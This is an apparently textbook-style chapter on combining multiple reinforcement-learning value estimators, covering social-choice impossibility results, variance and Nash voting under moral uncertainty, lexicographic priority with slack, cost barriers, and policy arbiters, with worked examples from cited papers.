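| Majority vote on each pair | Universality | Some sets of rankings produce a cycle |
| Rank vote | Independence | Extra actions widen the gaps between ranks |
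| Sum of values divided by their spread | Independence | Extra actions change the spread |
| Always following one estimator | Non-dictatorship | The other estimators never matter |

The vote by top choices also gives up independence, because a new action can take first places from an old one.

The delivery robot shows how a rank vote fails. With three actions, each estimator gives 2 points to the action it ranks first and 1 to the second, so C beats A by 4 points to 3. Suppose the robot then gets two more actions, with values of 6, −1, 1 and 5, −2, 0. Every estimator ranks both below A, and only the speed estimator ranks them above C, which widens A's lead over C in that ranking. With five actions, a first place earns 4 points, a second place 3, and so on down to 0, so A now beats C by 9 points to 8.

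A designer who can justify a common scale no longer needs scale invariance. Roberts describes which rules each kind of comparison allows. If only gains are comparable, so that a point of speed has a known worth in points of battery life, the rules that meet the other conditions are weighted sums. If only levels are comparable, so that one can tell which goal is worse served, the rule must judge each action by a single estimate, such as the lowest. Subtracting 5 from all of one estimator's values changes levels but not gains, which is why it changed the minimum rule's choice for the robot but not the mean's.

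### Variance voting

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) looked for rules that work when no common scale exists. Their agents take several ethical theories into account. Each theory i has its own value estimator Qᵢ and a credence Cᵢ, the probability the designer assigns to the theory being right.

They tested the agents on grids based on the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent reaches a switch and diverts it towards one bystander. The utilitarian values count everyone harmed, so they are −1 for switching and −X for doing nothing. The deontological values, which stand for rule-based ethics, count only harm that the agent causes, so they are −1 for switching and 0 for doing nothing.

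Nobody can say whether causing harm should be valued at −1 or −10, since both express the same preference. But the choice can change the action of an agent that weights the values by credence and adds them up. With five people on the track, the agent switches if its credence in utilitarianism is above 0.2 when harm is valued at −1, but only if it is above 0.71 when harm is valued at −10.

Variance voting removes this dependence by dividing each theory's values by their typical spread, an approach that the philosopher William MacAskill had defended for single decisions. Ecoffet and Lehman extended it to sequences of decisions:

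σᵢ² = the variance of Qᵢ(s, a) across the actions, averaged over the states the agent meets

chosen action = the action with the largest sum of Cᵢ × [Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)] / σᵢ

Here μᵢ(s) is the theory's mean value over the actions in state s. Multiplying a theory's values by ten also multiplies σᵢ by ten, so its votes stay the same.

Averaging the variance over many states lets the rule respond to how much is at stake. With only two actions, the values in any one state lie one standard deviation either side of their mean, so dividing by that state's own spread would make every decision count equally. In the experiments, X varied evenly between 1 and 10. If each episode had just one decision, the utilitarian σ would be about 2.6 and the deontological σ 0.5, so an agent with equal credences would switch only when X was above about 6.2.

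The estimators learn with Sarsa rather than Q-learning. Ecoffet and Lehman compared the two in a version of the trolley problem where the agent can stop the trolley by pushing a large man onto the track, but must first lie to a guard. With Q-learning, the agent often lied and then didn't push the man, because the utilitarian estimator valued the lie as if the push would certainly follow. This outcome satisfies neither theory, since the lie breaks a rule and saves nobody. With Sarsa, the agent avoided it apart from minor training errors.

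Once the spreads settle, variance voting is a weighted sum with weights Cᵢ/σᵢ, so it satisfies unanimity. But the spreads may never settle, because they depend on which states the agent visits. In one small example with two equally credible theories, following theory 2 leads to a state that raises theory 2's average variance to 1,300, compared with 1,252 for theory 1. This weakens theory 2's vote, so the agent switches to theory 1. The figures then reverse, and the agent alternates between the two theories forever. This did not happen in the trolley experiments, although the choices in the guard version oscillated slightly.

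### Nash voting

In Ecoffet and Lehman's other method, Nash voting, a separate network for each theory learns how to vote. At every step, it gives each action a vote Vᵢ(a), which can be positive or negative:

chosen action = the action with the largest sum of Cᵢ × Vᵢ(a)

cost to theory i = the sum of |Vᵢ(a)| over all the actions

Every network starts the episode with the same budget and spends it on votes until it runs out. Each network learns to spend its budget in the way that earns its own theory the most value, while the others do the same. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, in which no network could do better by changing only its own votes. The result doesn't depend on the theories' scales, because rescaling a theory's values doesn't change which votes earn it the most value.

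The credences multiply the votes instead of setting the budgets because otherwise splitting a theory into versions could change the winner. Suppose each theory had a budget equal to its credence, and a vote of size v used v² of it. With credences of 0.6 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for deontology, the largest votes would be √0.6 ≈ 0.77 and √0.4 ≈ 0.63, so utilitarianism would win. But if deontology were split into two versions with the same preference here, each with a credence of 0.2, their combined vote would be 2 × √0.2 ≈ 0.89, and deontology would win.

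In the basic trolley problem, Nash voting was insensitive to stakes. The theory with the higher credence won whether the trolley threatened two people or ten. There was only one decision to vote on, so saving any of the voting budget had no benefit, and each network used all of it even for a slight preference. When each episode contained two trolley problems and the number of people threatened in the second was unknown, the networks saved some of their budget if little was at stake in the first, and the agent became somewhat sensitive to stakes.

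The other failure was a lack of compromise. In a version with three options, the values with five people on the main track are:

| Theory | Push the man | Switch, harming two | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Deontological | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Switching is the second choice of both theories and not much worse than the first for either. Under Nash voting, the agent almost never switched. It took the first choice of whichever theory had the higher credence, even when the margin was small. Under variance voting, it readily switched when the credences were similar. If this state is considered alone, both theories' values have the same spread, and variance voting leads to switching whenever the credence in utilitarianism is between 0.25 and 0.75.

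Both failures come from tactical voting, in which a voter misreports its preferences to get a better result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite's theorem that, unless one voter is a dictator, any rule that always picks a single winner and can select at least three different options sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting a ranking. To test the role of tactics, Ecoffet and Lehman trained the networks against opponents whose values changed at random, so the networks could no longer tailor their votes to a known opponent. The agent then sometimes compromised.

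An estimator that learns only to predict reward has no incentive to exaggerate. Tactical voting becomes a concern when training rewards each estimator for having its preferred action chosen, or when the votes come from people. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that a reward model fitted to several annotators' comparisons is a rule for combining preferences, so annotators could have a reason to misreport theirs to influence the result. Lehtinen argues in *A Welfarist Critique of Social Choice Theory* that tactical voting can also be beneficial. For example, Nash voting responded to stakes only because voters saved votes for more important decisions.

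Ecoffet and Lehman also showed that variance voting is a restricted form of Nash voting. Suppose each network may only rescale and shift its theory's true Q-values, each vote uses up its square from the voting budget, and the sequence of states is fixed. Shifting every vote by the same amount doesn't affect the winner, so the network centres the values on their mean, which uses the least budget. It then scales the votes up as far as the budget allows, which amounts to dividing by the average spread.

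The experiments are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. The researchers trained each variant only once, and Nash voting was often unstable. In the unstable cases, they presented the stage of training they judged most representative, which was not always the last.

### An option nobody wants

Variance voting has a different weakness, which is that adding an action the agent never chooses can change its decision. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that harms a large number of people, and both theories rank it last by a wide margin. The agent never chose it, but adding it made the agent do nothing in many cases where it would otherwise have switched.

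The calculation below shows how this happens in a single state. It simplifies their method by using the spread in that state instead of the average over all states. The credences are 0.6 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for deontology.

| | Switch | Do nothing | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian value | −1 | −5 | −300 |
| Deontological value | −1 | 0 | −10 |
| **Without doomsday** | | | |
| Utilitarian vote | 1 | −1 | |
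| Deontological vote | −1 | 1 | |
| Weighted total | 0.20 | −0.20 | |
| **With doomsday** | | | |
| Utilitarian vote | 0.721 | 0.693 | −1.414 |
| Deontological vote | 0.593 | 0.815 | −1.408 |
| Weighted total | 0.670 | 0.742 | −1.412 |

Adding the doomsday option changes the agent's choice from switching to doing nothing. It raises the standard deviation of the utilitarian values from 2 to 140, and that of the deontological values from 0.5 to 4.5. Most of each theory's voting power now goes against doomsday, and the share is larger for utilitarianism. Dividing by the standard deviation now shrinks the utilitarian gap between switching and doing nothing from 2 to 0.03, but the deontological gap only from 2 to 0.22. The agent now needs a credence in utilitarianism of about 0.89 to switch, up from just over 0.5.

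One remedy is to remove, before calculating the spread, any action that every theory ranks below some other action. Ecoffet and Lehman reply that a third theory with a tiny credence could keep doomsday on the list. In the example, suppose a theory with a credence of 0.001 ranks doomsday first and the other two actions equally. Doomsday then stays on the list and the agent does nothing, so the theory has changed the decision despite having no preference between the other two actions.

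Nash voting was immune to the doomsday option in the experiment. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that it satisfies independence but not unanimity, though they have no proof of either.

Drawing a theory at random in proportion to its credence avoids the theorem, which covers only deterministic rules. But this method can't choose a compromise that no theory ranks first, and repeating the draw is dangerous. If a theory with a credence of 0.001 favours a disastrous action, an agent that draws again at each step has a 63% chance of taking that action within 1,000 steps. An agent could draw once and keep the result, but different teams may deploy many agents, each making its own draw.

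### Is a common scale impossible or only hard to find?

All these difficulties depend on the assumption that the goals can't share a scale. Ecoffet and Lehman acknowledge that finding one might be difficult rather than impossible. Researchers could ask experts to value the outcomes directly, or ask them which action they would take under moral uncertainty and infer the scale from their answers. Roberts similarly distinguishes meaningless comparisons from those that are meaningful but unavailable, and argues that the unavailable ones can often be estimated.

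For most engineering goals, the reply is convincing. A late delivery may cost the company a refund, and a worn battery costs money to replace. The estimate can also be rough. For the delivery robot, C beats A once a pedestrian point is worth more than 1.2 of the other points, so designers who disagree about whether it is worth two or twenty can still agree on the action.

The reply is weaker for ethical theories, because experts may disagree about the scale as much as about the theories. Roberts (1996), in *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility*, studied how to merge several people's comparisons into one. Under mild conditions, if the comparisons cover only levels and differences, the merged scale must be one person's, and everyone else's opinion is lost. If they also have a meaningful zero, they can be combined by multiplication. For example, if one expert thinks a point of one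 goal is worth 1 point of another and a second expert thinks it is worth 100, the geometric mean gives a rate of 10.

Refusing to compare the goals isn't really an alternative, however. Many social choice theorists hold that there are two ways to escape Arrow's result, allowing comparisons between people or dropping independence. Baccelli (2022) argues in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* that dropping independence lets some comparisons back in. Variance voting clearly does this, since it treats one standard deviation of each theory's values as equivalent. Before weighting by credence, this makes one deontological point worth 4 utilitarian points in the example without the doomsday action and 31 with it. An exchange rate set by an expert might be wrong, but it wouldn't change nearly eightfold because of an action the agent will never take.

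## Priority orderings, thresholds and vetoes

Designers who can't agree on how to weight two goals may instead rank them, so that the lower goal counts only when the higher one leaves more than one action to choose from. They may also set a limit on one goal and pursue the other within it. Both approaches appeal most when one of the goals is safety, because in a weighted sum, a large enough reward outweighs any danger.

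### Strict priority and slack

Under strict, or lexicographic, priority, the agent takes the action with the highest value for the most important goal and uses the next goal only to break ties. If the delivery robot puts pedestrians first, it takes C, which scores 5 on that goal against 4 for B and 0 for A, however slow C is. The rule needs no common scale, since rescaling a goal's values doesn't change their order. Of the five conditions that no rule can meet together, it violates non-dictatorship, because the top estimator alone decides between any two actions it scores differently.

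A strict priority ordering can be unreasonable even when the values are exact. *Choice by lexicographic semiorders* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2009) gives the example of a house buyer who cares most about price. Hardly any such buyer would turn down a much better neighbourhood to save a few dollars.

With learned values, strict priority can also make the choice depend on random estimation errors. Suppose two actions are equally safe, but their safety estimates have independent errors drawn from the same normal distribution. The estimates will almost never tie, so the agent is equally likely to pick either action, even if one brings a hundred times the reward of the other.

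The usual remedy is to ignore small differences, up to an amount called the slack:

1. Find the highest value that any available action has for the top goal.
2. Keep every action whose value is within the slack of it.
3. Among these, take the action with the highest value for the next goal.

With a slack of 1.5 and speed as its next goal, the delivery robot keeps B and C as options and chooses B. In the noisy example, the same slack raises the chance of choosing the more rewarding action from 50 to 86 per cent. But if that action is really 2 points less safe, the agent chooses it 36 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent under strict priority.

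Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) prove in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with a little slack can learn the policy that strict priority would choose if the values were exact. The proof requires the usual conditions for learning values in a table, and the slack must be positive but smaller than any real difference between two actions' values. Designers seldom know those differences in advance. The slack can safely shrink to zero only if it shrinks more slowly than the errors in the learned values. Otherwise the agent may keep treating one of two equally good actions as worse.

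A larger slack can cost far more than its size suggests, because the agent can use it at every step. Skalse and colleagues show that the loss on the top goal can reach

slack / (1 − γ)

For a slack of 1.5, the limit is 15 at γ = 0.9 and 150 at γ = 0.99. The same limit applies to the second goal, but the third has none. Slack on the top goal may allow an action that is slightly better for the second goal and disastrous for the third.

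Skalse and colleagues compared agents that put safety before reward with three algorithms that maximise reward under a constraint. In a grid with unsafe squares, one of the priority agents was the safest but never earned any reward. Two others were about as safe as most of the constrained agents and earned the most reward. In a task of driving through a busy intersection, every algorithm had about as many collisions as a random driver, but the priority agents still learned to earn more reward. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully. A designer who ranked safety first might disagree, because the agents got better at crossing the intersection without getting safer.

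### Learning one task within the limits of another

Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to write slack as a sum of values. The agent first learns Q₁ for the more important task. It then marks each action with c₁ = 1 if its value is within the slack of the best, and c₁ = 0 if not. With two tasks, the agent acts on

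Q(s, a) = ln c₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a)

The logarithm of 1 is 0, so permitted actions keep their values for the second task. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so a forbidden action has a value of minus infinity however large its reward. If there are more tasks, the agent learns them in order of priority, each within the limits set by all higher-priority tasks.

This order of learning protects Q₂ from the illusion of control, because its training targets consider only permitted actions, and the second task does choose among those at every later step. Rietz and colleagues also tested an agent without this training. It had to reach a goal at the top of a map without hitting an obstacle shaped like an upside-down U. When they combined values from two separately trained tasks, the agent never hit the obstacle but sometimes got stuck inside the U, because Q₂ had learned to head straight for the goal.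 After they retrained Q₂ within the limits, using only data recorded earlier, the agent drove out of the U and around it, and did as well as a path-planning algorithm.

Rietz and colleagues compared their method with five others, including one that penalised the agent for exceeding the slack. Only their method stayed free of collisions while learning to reach the goal. Some of the others scored better on reaching the goal because they cut through the obstacle. On a simulated robot arm, adding the two tasks' values sent the arm through a forbidden area, which the prioritised agent avoided even before retraining.

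The designer still has to choose the slack by hand. Rietz and colleagues suggest looking at the values in a few important states and choosing a slack that excludes unwanted actions. The choice depends on the scale of Q₁, since multiplying all its values by ten makes a slack of 1.5 a tenth as permissive. Skalse and colleagues mention setting the slack as a proportion of the highest value, which removes the dependence on scale, but adding a constant to every value would then change the slack.

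### A veto based on estimated cost

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, use learned cost estimates to restrain a policy that has finished training. The policy adapts to new tasks by taking its recent experience as input. Several critics estimate the future cost of each candidate action, and the method pessimistically uses the highest estimate:

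margin = remaining budget − highest estimated cost

The remaining budget is the amount allowed for the episode minus the costs so far. In the hard version, the agent may not take an action with a negative margin. If every candidate's margin is negative, it takes the action with the lowest estimated cost.

Kwon and colleagues prefer a softer version, because a small error in a critic can change which actions the hard version blocks. The softer version multiplies an action's weight by exp(−overspend), where overspend is the estimated cost minus the remaining budget, if positive. An overspend of 1 reduces the weight to 37 per cent of its original value, and an overspend of 3 reduces it to 5 per cent. Unlike the hard version, this allows trade-offs. The reduction also depends on the unit of cost. If the unit is a tenth as large, an overspend of 1 becomes 10, and the weight falls to 0.005 per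 cent.

The researchers tested the soft version in five environments, comparing it with the same kind of policy without the barrier. These are the averages per episode for three of them:

| Environment | Reward without | Reward with | Cost without | Cost with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room with hidden obstacles | 0.62 | 0.90 | 1.66 | 0.87 |
| Four-legged robot | 248 | 324 | 1.34 | 0.34 |
| Running robot | 253 | 154 | 1.84 | 0.35 |

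In the other two tasks, both of which involved navigation, costs were higher at first but lower from the second or third episode onwards. The running robot earned much less reward, possibly because the model's prediction errors were largest on that task and the barrier became too cautious. The extra training also changed the network that the policy uses to interpret its experience, so the barrier may not account for all the gains.

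When Kwon and colleagues varied the budget, average costs stayed within it except when the budget was close to zero. The hard version gave similar results in most environments. The researchers also prove a lower bound on the next step's margin and extend it to a bound on the cost of a whole episode. Both bounds allow for errors in the critics and the model, so they don't guarantee that the agent will stay within its budget.

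### How slack makes choices inconsistent

Suppose three actions have the following values for safety and reward: A (10, 0), B (9, 1) and C (8, 2). An agent that puts safety first, with a slack of 1.5, prefers B to A, because their safety differs by only 1 and B has more reward. For the same reason, it prefers C to B. But it prefers A to C, because their safety differs by 2, which is more than the slack, so its preferences form a cycle.

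| Available actions | Strict priority | Slack of 1.5 | Safety of at least 8.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | B |
| B and C | B | C | B |
| A and C | A | A | A |
| A, B and C | A | B | B |

When all three actions are available, the agent rejects C because it is too far below A on safety, and picks B. If A is removed, B becomes the safest action, C falls within the slack, and the agent picks C. Removing an action the agent hadn't chosen changes its choice, so the rule violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

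*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes the same cycle in human choice. In one example, an employer who values intelligence above experience but knows that test scores are unreliable hires the more experienced candidate when scores differ by three points or less. In another, a buyer starts with a car for $2,089 and accepts one accessory after another because each adds little to the price. The car ends up costing $2,593, and the buyer would now rather have the basic model.

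To test whether people choose this way, Tversky offered students pairs of gambles in which the better chance of winning came with the smaller prize. Many chose the larger prize when the chances were close and the better chance when they were far apart. Six of the eight students in the main experiment had cyclic preferences, and the cycles were statistically significant for five. Tversky had selected these eight from 18 because they showed signs of the pattern, so the result doesn't indicate how common it is. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober re-examined his data in *Transitivity of Preferences* and argue that there is still no unambiguous evidence of such cycles in people. In an agent programmed with slack, the cycle follows from the rule.

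Tversky's rule compares two options at a time. Manzini and Mariotti extended it to larger sets by eliminating options one criterion at a time. The agent above uses this method to choose among all three actions. Elimination always leaves at least one option, even when the preferences between pairs form a cycle.

### Fixed limits

The rule in the last column of the table uses a fixed limit, taking the most rewarding action with a safety of at least 8.5. It has no cycle, because whether an action qualifies doesn't depend on what else is available. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates the difference between slack and a fixed limit with a journey. Slack allows a trip at most 20 per cent slower than the fastest possible one, while a fixed limit might require arrival within 30 minutes.

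Fixed limits are more sensitive than slack to errors that affect all actions equally. If every safety estimate is one point too high, slack still leads to B, because the differences haven't changed. But C now appears to have a safety of 9, so it passes the fixed limit and wins. In *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024) measured this effect with ten ways of collecting treasure that took different amounts of time. Raising all the estimates equally never changed the choice made with a weighted sum. With a rule that maximised treasure within a time limit, even a slight increase caused many wrong choices, and a large one made nearly all of them wrong.

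A fixed limit on a total also makes the right action depend on the past. A driver with 30 minutes for a trip needs to know how much time has passed as well as where the car is. According to *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Q-learning with thresholds performs very poorly in most cases because its values depend on more than the current state. Kwon and colleagues' barrier uses the remaining budget, which provides the missing information.

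### Averages that mislead

Vamplew and colleagues also identified a problem they call value function interference, which can affect any rule other than a weighted sum. A Q-value is an average over possible futures, and scoring that average can give a different result from scoring each future and then averaging the scores.

In one example, an agent has three goals and scores an outcome as twice the first goal's value minus the product of the other two goals' values. It can go left or right. Going left leads to a choice between two equally good options.

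| Route | Values for the three goals | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Left, then option 1 | 7, −1, −5 | 9 |
| Left, then option 2 | 7, −5, −1 | 9 |
| Left, average of both options | 7, −3, −3 | 5 |
| Right | 8, −3, −3 | 7 |

The environment is deterministic, but an agent that breaks ties at random will sometimes take option 1 and sometimes option 2. The values it learns for going left approach the average of the two, which scores only 5, so it goes right and gets 7 when it could have had 9 by going left. With a weighted sum, the average of two equally good options scores the same as each of them, so this problem can't arise.

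Slack can cause the same mistake. Suppose one route leads to a choice between (10, 5) and (9, 5) in safety and reward, while another leads to (11.2, 3). With a slack of 1.5, the agent is indifferent between the two options on the first route. If it chooses between them at random, that route's average safety is 9.5, which is more than 1.5 below 11.2, so the route doesn't qualify. If it always took (10, 5), the route would qualify and bring more reward than the second. Strict priority avoids this problem because two actions tie only if they are equal for every goal.

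In the experiments, always breaking ties in the same way, rather than at random, prevented the wrong final choice in almost 30 per cent of all trials. It didn't prevent every error, because the agent's preferred option can keep changing while it learns. Lowering the value of one tied option by 0.0001 led to the right choice in nearly every trial.

When outcomes are random, a veto based on the average may fail to block the outcomes it is meant to prevent. An action with a penalty of 0 nine times in ten and 10 otherwise has an average penalty of 1, so it passes a limit of 1. Averaging may suit a delivery company that cares about its total costs, but not a patient who will have a treatment only once. Vamplew and colleagues suggest learning the whole distribution of outcomes. They also discuss training a single estimator on the combined score as a remedy, but the agent then no longer has separate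 values for each goal.

### The case for a hard limit

Tversky doubted that cyclic choices are necessarily irrational. Comparing options one feature at a time takes less effort than weighing everything together, and it may approximate a person's true preferences well. But this depends on the options not being designed to exploit the shortcut, as they were in his experiments. Someone who controls which options an agent sees can use its cyclic choices to leave it worse off.

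Slack also guarantees that the agent never chooses an action whose estimated safety is more than 1.5 points below that of the safest available action. For a single decision, this guarantee may well be worth some inconsistency, especially if nobody can say how much reward would justify a greater danger. It is weaker over a series of decisions. A team that approves each new version of a robot if it is at most 1.5 points less safe than the last would replace A with B and then B with C, although it would have rejected C as a direct replacement for A. Comparing every version with A would prevent this.

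But a fixed limit is a hard limit that doesn't make choices inconsistent, so the argument for accepting inconsistency applies mainly when designers can't set one. Skalse and colleagues describe a case in which designers want an agent to be as safe as possible but don't know what level of safety is achievable. If designers know what level they need, a fixed limit is the better choice for a single decision, as long as they allow a margin for error. Without that margin, an agent searching for the most reward will tend to find actions that only appear to meet the limit.

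## Letting one estimator decide, and learning which

An agent can choose each action using only one of its estimators instead of combining them. The designer then doesn't have to weight or rank the goals in advance, but the agent needs a way to select an estimator for each decision.

### Following the highest value

The simplest method takes whichever action has the highest value on any estimator. The delivery robot therefore takes A, whose 10 for speed is the largest number in the table, even though A scores 0 for keeping clear of pedestrians. Multiplying the pedestrian values by ten makes C's 50 the largest number, so the choice depends on the estimators' scales, as it does when their values are summed.

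The method is nevertheless sound under the right conditions. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, call it generalised policy improvement. The agent has several policies and a value estimator for each, which predicts the reward from taking an action now and following that policy afterwards. If the values are exact and all concern the same reward, an agent that always takes the action with the highest value does at least as well as every one of its policies, from every state:

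Qπ(s, a) ≥ the highest of Qπ₁(s, a), Qπ₂(s, a), …

The agent can also do better than all of the policies its estimators evaluate. Suppose it starts in a room where it can stop or move to a second room for a reward of 1. In the second room, it can stop or open a box for a reward of 5. Policy 1 moves to the second room and stops there. Policy 2 stops in the first room, but would open the box if it were in the second. From the first room, policy 1 earns 1 and policy 2 earns nothing. But with γ = 0.9, policy 2's estimator gives moving a value of 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so the agent moves, opens the box and collects both rewards.

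The illusion of control does no harm here, because the agent switches policies only when the new policy's value is at least as high. The values may underestimate how well the combined agent will do but, unlike a sum of separately maximised values, they can't overestimate it.

Barreto and colleagues designed the method for agents whose tasks change. For each policy, the agent learns the expected discounted amount of several features, such as deliveries made and battery used. It can then recalculate the policy's value for any new reward based on those features. A policy expected to make 3 deliveries and use 2 units of battery is worth 2 if each delivery adds 1 to the reward and each unit of battery subtracts 0.5, but −1 if each unit subtracts 2. The values of all the old policies are then measured in the new task's reward. In tests on navigation tasks and a simulated robot arm, the method did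 significantly better than the alternatives.

The guarantee no longer holds when the estimators predict different rewards, because a high value for speed implies nothing about pedestrians. It also fails when they predict the same reward on different scales. Even on one scale, errors can be costly. If every value may be wrong by up to ε, the agent can do worse than its best policy by as much as

2ε / (1 − γ)

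An error of 0.1 gives 2 at γ = 0.9 and 20 at γ = 0.99. The method also favours estimators that are too optimistic. If one estimator values a policy at 9 when it is worth 6, and another correctly values its policy at 8, the agent follows the worse policy.

### One value function to judge every policy

Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *World-Model Policy Arbiter for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much this optimism matters. They used six different algorithms to train policies that steer a simulated robot or other agent to a goal chosen by the user. The policies' own values were not comparable. Some algorithms learned discounted rewards, others learned distances or similarity scores, and one learned no values at all. The researchers therefore left the policies unchanged and added an arbiter:

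1. The arbiter uses a learned model of the environment to predict what each policy would do over the next k steps.
2. It scores the predicted states with one shared value function and gives each policy the highest score along its path.
3. The policy with the highest score acts in the real environment for c steps, and the process repeats.

On 18 datasets covering mazes, object handling and button puzzles, the arbiter succeeded 58% of the time on average. The best single policy for each dataset averaged 44%, and switching between policies at random averaged 39%. The arbiter was significantly better than the best policy on 12 datasets and significantly worse on one.

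Much of the gain came from combining policies with different strengths. When a robot arm had to move two cubes, the best single policy succeeded in 36% of episodes and the arbiter in 69%. Choosing one policy for each whole episode would have succeeded in at most 57%, even with hindsight, so the arbiter could reach 69% only by switching policies within episodes. In one episode, a policy that succeeded only 5% of the time on its own moved the gripper to the next cube, and the best policy then grasped and placed it.

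The researchers then had each policy's own value function score its predicted path. To make the comparison fair, they used only the three policies whose value functions had the same type of training, reward and discount factor. Average success was 4 points below that of the best of the three, whereas using the shared value function raised it to 11 points above. In a maze with a four-legged robot, the arbiter kept choosing a policy that succeeds 19% of the time over one that succeeds 90%. On most datasets, the policy with the most optimistic value function was chosen first in over 90% of episodes and was rarely replaced afterwards.

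Optimism is one cause of this failure, and the type of training may be another, but a difference in units cannot explain it. The training teaches an estimator to predict what the best recorded actions could achieve from a state, which may differ from what its own policy will achieve. If the policies share a value function, an error about a state affects every policy that reaches it, so no policy gains an advantage merely because its own estimator gives higher values.

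Quan and colleagues also prove that the arbiter will beat the best single policy if the policies offer useful alternatives, the scores separate good choices from bad ones, and prediction errors rarely reverse the ranking of those choices. These conditions concern true chances of success, so a developer can't confirm them from the scores alone.

### How long each policy keeps control

If the arbiter reconsiders at every step, it may interrupt a policy before it finishes a movement. It also has to predict all the policies' futures each time. Quan and colleagues therefore made the chosen policy keep control for a fixed commitment interval. The results below are for three tasks in which the arbiter looked ten steps ahead:

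| Task | Steps between decisions | Success | Switches per episode | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cubes | 1 | 64% | 90 | 27.6 ms |
| | 5 | 75% | 30 | 5.9 ms |
| | 10 | 73% | 19 | 2.9 ms |
| Scene with several objects | 1 | 89% | 85 | 31.8 ms |
| | 5 | 93% | 29 | 6.6 ms |
| | 10 | 87% | 21 | 3.0 ms |
| Button puzzle | 1 | 55% | 131 | 41.5 ms |
| | 5 | 54% | 49 | 6.7 ms |
| | 10 | 51% | 29 | 4.5 ms |

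Commitment clearly improved success only with the two cubes. In the other tasks, the differences were close to the margin of error, so the main benefit was less computation. Frequent switching can therefore be harmful, though it often wasn't in these tests.

An arbiter that decides less often needs to score each policy over all the steps until its next decision. The researchers also tested a simpler arbiter that scored each policy only on its next action. On one button puzzle, it succeeded 96% of the time when it decided at every step, but only 76% when it decided every ten steps, because its score ignored what the policy would do in the other nine.

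An arbiter that regularly reconsiders its choice of policy doesn't always free an agent that is stuck. In a simple maze, the arbiter succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 89% for random switching and 94 to 99% for switching to a different policy at random whenever the agent stopped moving. The arbiter could keep selecting a policy that had stalled, much as an agent that adds up values can stay in an attractor.

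The agent can also learn when comparing futures is worth the computing time. In *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents*, Admoni, Ziser and colleagues (2026) used games whose state a program can copy, so they could run one policy several times from the same point and continue from the best result. They kept 69% of the improvement with 48% as many comparisons by using a learned predictor of when the results would differ most. However, most of the improvement came from keeping lucky outcomes of the same action rather than choosing better actions. Quan and colleagues' arbiter cannot keep lucky outcomes, because it only predicts the futures and must then act in the real environment.

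### Giving control to the estimator with the most to lose

A high value doesn't mean that an estimator's choice matters much. If it values every action at 100, the agent loses nothing by following another estimator. Humphrys (1995), in *W-learning*, proposed a method in which estimators compete for control of a robot. Humphrys, in *Action Selection in a hypothetical house robot*, explains that Q-values also show how much an estimator loses if the robot does not take its preferred action. W-learning gives control to the estimator with the largest expected loss. Each of the others updates its expected loss from what happens after the robot takes a different action:

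loss = Qᵢ(s, its best action) − [rᵢ + γ max Qᵢ(s′, ·)]

The losses for the delivery robot are:

| Action taken | Loss in speed | Loss in keeping clear of pedestrians | Loss in saving battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 7 | 0 | 0 |

If the pedestrian estimator starts in control, the robot takes C. The speed estimator's loss under C is 7, so it takes over and the robot takes A. The pedestrian estimator's loss under A is only 5, so the speed estimator stays in control. Adding a constant to all of an estimator's values doesn't change the losses, because they are differences between values. But multiplying the pedestrian estimator's values by ten raises its loss under A to 50, and the robot switches to C.

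W-learning can miss a good compromise because the robot only takes actions that some estimator ranks first. In the earlier example with values of 10, 9, 0 and 0, 9, 10, one estimator always loses 10, although each would lose only 1 if the robot took the middle action.

The formula is also subject to a form of the illusion of control, since it assumes that the estimator will choose every action from the next step on. Suppose an estimator's goal is worth 10 and γ is 0.9. The estimator loses 1 for each step it waits, so a rival that would lose 2 by giving way at any step keeps control. The first estimator never reaches its goal, although it never records a loss above 1.

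Simpkins and Isbell report that a later version, in which the estimators negotiate, did worse than adding the estimators' values on problems like their rabbit-and-wolf example. However, *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimisation in Autonomous Systems* (2024) still uses W-learning, implemented with neural networks.

### An arbiter with its own reward

Simpkins and Isbell's algorithm, Arbi-Q, learns which estimator to follow. The arbiter is a reinforcement learner whose actions are the choices of estimator, and it has its own reward for how well the agent does overall. At each step:

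1. The arbiter observes the state and selects an estimator, usually the one it values most.
2. The selected estimator picks the action, usually the one it values most.
3. The agent takes the action and observes the result.
4. The arbiter updates its value for having selected that estimator, using its own reward.
5. Every estimator updates its value for the action taken, using its own reward.

The arbiter doesn't compare the estimators' values, so those values don't need a common scale. The design gives one special component the final say, so it does not satisfy the non-dictatorship condition of the impossibility result.

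In the experiment, the rabbit moved around a 5 × 5 grid with food and a wolf, and reappeared elsewhere if the wolf caught it. The rewards per step were:

| | Finding food | Meeting the wolf | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food estimator | 1 | – | −0.1 |
| Wolf estimator | – | −1 | 0.1 |
| Arbiter | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

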